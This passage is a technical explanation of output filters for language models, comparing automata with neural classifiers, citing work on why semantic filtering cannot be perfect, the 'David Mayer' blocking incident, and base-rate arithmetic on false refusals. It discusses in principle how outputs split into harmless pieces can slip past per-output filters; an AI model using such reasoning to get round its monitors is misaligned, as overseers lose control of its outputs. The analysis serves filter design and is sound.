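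Li and Cotterell trained transformers on strings of up to 40 symbols and tested them on strings of 41 to 500. They trained each network 15 times, with different random starting points and learning rates. At least one run was perfect on each of the five languages in their theoretical class. Outside that class, the best run for each language scored 83.3% on a language that requires a counter, at most 87.7% on shallow bracket matching, and 52.1% on whether a letter occurs an even number of times, where guessing would score about 50%.

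The transformers had enough precision to do more than the theory for rounded networks allows, but they did not learn to do it. Rounding did not cause this failure, because the test strings were short enough for attention to cover every position. The training data do not explain it either, because an LSTM, an older kind of network that reads one symbol at a time and updates a memory, was perfect in its best run on every task.

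Lin and Barcelo discuss a likely reason transformers fail on even and odd counts, which is that changing any single letter changes the correct answer. Changing one letter seldom changes which letter is in the majority, and they describe majority as efficiently trainable. The poor result on even and odd counts therefore does not show that transformers fail at all counting tasks.

It is also hard to know in advance how long the training strings must be for a network to handle all longer ones correctly. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (2026) shows that no algorithm can compute this length for C-RASP in general, though computable bounds exist for the part of C-RASP that counts only up to a threshold.

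A designer might want to prove that a finished classifier never passes text of a certain kind. This is a standard calculation for automata, but it can be harder for neural networks. Lin and Barcelo report that for one simplified class of transformers, whose attention averages the best-matching positions, no algorithm can decide whether a network accepts at least one text. For another simplified class, with no position encodings and attention that selects a single position, an algorithm exists but may need exponential memory.

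If a designer can state a rule exactly, an automaton or a program with a few counters will enforce it correctly on outputs of any length, so there is little reason to train a classifier. Classifiers are useful for rules that nobody can state exactly.

### Rules about meaning

*LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes syntactic rules, which concern the symbols a text contains, from semantic rules, which concern its meaning. A ban on every word in a given list is syntactic, while a ban on instructions for illegal activities is semantic.

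An automaton can enforce only syntactic rules, so a designer with a semantic rule has to find patterns that approximate it. Schneider describes the same problem for programs. His two-state automaton prevents a program from sending messages after it reads a file, but only if the designer has identified every way the program can send one, and some of these may be hard to find.

In late 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT could not write the name "David Mayer". Its replies broke off at the name with an error message. OpenAI said that one of its tools had flagged the name by mistake. From the outside, the tool worked like a truncation automaton, which stops a text at a forbidden item whatever the context. A rule that matches only the letters of a name cannot distinguish between the many people called David Mayer, or determine whether a sentence says anything private about one of them.

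Such a filter also misses violations. The sentence *My neighbour has stopped working because of her chemotherapy* reveals an illness without containing a name, a number or the word *cancer*. A classifier trained on many examples might recognize this as private. Adding *chemotherapy* to a list of forbidden words would catch the sentence, but it would also block most articles about cancer treatment.

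### Is semantic filtering impossible?

Glukhov and colleagues argue that no filter can enforce semantic rules reliably, because language models can write programs. Suppose a filter could always determine whether a program would delete the user's files. We could then take any program *P* and write a new one that simulates *P* without letting it touch any files, then deletes the user's files when the simulation ends. The new program would delete the files if and only if *P* stops, so the filter could determine whether *P* stops. Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can do this for every program.

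Rice's theorem, which they use, generalizes this argument. It shows that no algorithm can correctly answer a question about input-output behavior for every program, unless the answer is the same for all programs. A neural classifier is an algorithm, so the theorem applies to it too, and replacing an automaton with a larger, better-trained network does not avoid the result.

The theorem shows only that a filter must make some mistakes. Those mistakes could be few and confined to strange programs that nobody would ask for.

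The theorem also allows a filter that never passes a harmful program. A filter can do this by blocking every program it cannot prove harmless, though it will also block some harmless ones. Glukhov and colleagues consider an extreme version that returns only outputs from an approved list. This is safe, but it gives up most of what makes a language model useful.

The theorem also does not cover most semantic rules, such as one about whether a sentence reveals somebody's illness. That rule is difficult because people disagree about borderline cases and because the answer may depend on facts outside the text, such as whether the person has already made the illness public.

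Rice's theorem assumes programs of unlimited length and computers with unlimited memory. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge this, but point out that verifying what programs do is difficult in practice too, as decades of work on detecting computer viruses show. There is a finite automaton that correctly classifies every program of at most 1,000 characters, but nobody could build it.

The paper's second argument does not depend on unlimited length. Whether a text is harmful can depend on what its reader can recover from it, which a filter cannot determine. A filter required to block every text from which some reader might recover something forbidden would have to block everything or nothing. Real filters need not meet this standard. A filter that stops most harmful texts that anyone can read still prevents harm, even if a determined person can get around it.

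Glukhov and colleagues also point out that outputs that are harmless separately may be harmful together. A filter that judges each output by itself cannot enforce a rule about the whole collection, for the same reason that Schneider's monitors can enforce only properties. They therefore recommend treating misuse as a computer security problem and supplementing filters with measures such as access controls and user monitoring.

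### Missed violations and false refusals

A classifier scores each reply, and the filter blocks those that score above a threshold the designer chooses. Lowering the threshold catches more violations but also blocks more harmless replies. The harm from these mistaken blocks depends on how common violations are. Suppose a system writes a million replies, of which 1,000 break a rule, and consider three possible thresholds.

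| Share of violations caught | Share of harmless replies blocked | Violations missed | Harmless replies blocked | Harmless share of all blocked replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 5% | 10 | 49,950 | 98% |
| 95% | 1% | 50 | 9,990 | 91% |
| 80% | 0.1% | 200 | 999 | 56% |

Even with the most lenient of these thresholds, more than half of the blocked replies are harmless, because harmless replies are so much more common. An error rate measured on a test set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless texts can therefore be misleading. A designer needs to know the rate of false refusals on ordinary traffic and how much harm each kind of mistake does. Letting one password through may do more harm than blocking a hundred harmless replies, but letting one mildly rude remark through probably does less.

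A pattern filter makes no errors if the pattern is the rule itself, as with a ban on numbers in a particular format. If the pattern only approximates a rule about meaning, the filter's errors are at least easy to explain. It misses every violation that doesn't match the pattern and blocks every harmless text that does.

Correcting a pattern is safer than correcting a classifier. When a designer adds an exception to a pattern, the texts that one version blocks and the other passes form a regular language, so the designer can build an automaton that accepts exactly those texts. After retraining a classifier, the designer can usually only test it on examples. Retraining may fix one false refusal and cause others in texts that nobody tested.

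Patterns also take much less computation to run. A deterministic automaton looks up one table entry per symbol, whereas a neural classifier has to run a network. On streaming text, a system can run the classifier less often, such as once every 50 tokens, but it then has to either hold those tokens back or accept that the user may see up to 49 tokens of a violation before the filter reacts.

### Using both

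Automata and classifiers are good at different things, so it makes sense to combine them. An automaton can block anything with a fixed format, such as an access key, and a classifier can classify the rest of the text by its meaning. The designer then has a proof for the part of the rule that concerns format, and that proof holds even if the classifier fails.

If a system blocks a reply when either of two filters flags it, the system misses fewer violations but makes more false refusals. Two filters that each miss 10% of violations would together miss only 1% if their errors were independent, but they seldom are. Two classifiers trained on the same examples may miss the same unusual phrasing, in which case the second adds little. The errors of an automaton and a classifier are less likely to coincide because the two work so differently.

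A system can also run a fast filter on every reply and a slower one only on the replies that the fast filter flags. If the fast filter flags 5% of replies, the slower one does a twentieth of the work it would do alone, and it can release the flagged replies that are harmless. But violations that the fast filter misses never reach the slower one, so the fast filter should flag too much rather than too little.

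For graded preferences, the most useful combination may be a classifier that marks each passage as a violation or as clean, followed by a program that counts the violations. The classifier's marks form the strings of *a*'s and *b*'s that the theory of violable constraints assumes. The program can apply a cap to the count, or compare several replies and choose the one with the fewest violations. A person can also see which passages the classifier marked as violations, which is more informative than one score for the whole reply.

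The classifier's mistakes add up over the length of the text. Suppose it wrongly marks 2% of clean passages, and these errors are independent. In a clean answer of 50 passages, it marks one on average. If the system blocks every answer with a marked passage, it blocks 64% of clean answers of this length. If it allows up to two marks, it blocks only 8%, but it also passes answers with one or two real violations.

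A ranker does not need an allowance for false marks, because it compares replies with each other. If the replies are about equally long, each has about the same number of false marks, and a reply with six real violations will still usually lose to one with none. If their lengths differ, the longer replies get more false marks, so the ranker tends to choose short replies even when the long ones have no more real violations.
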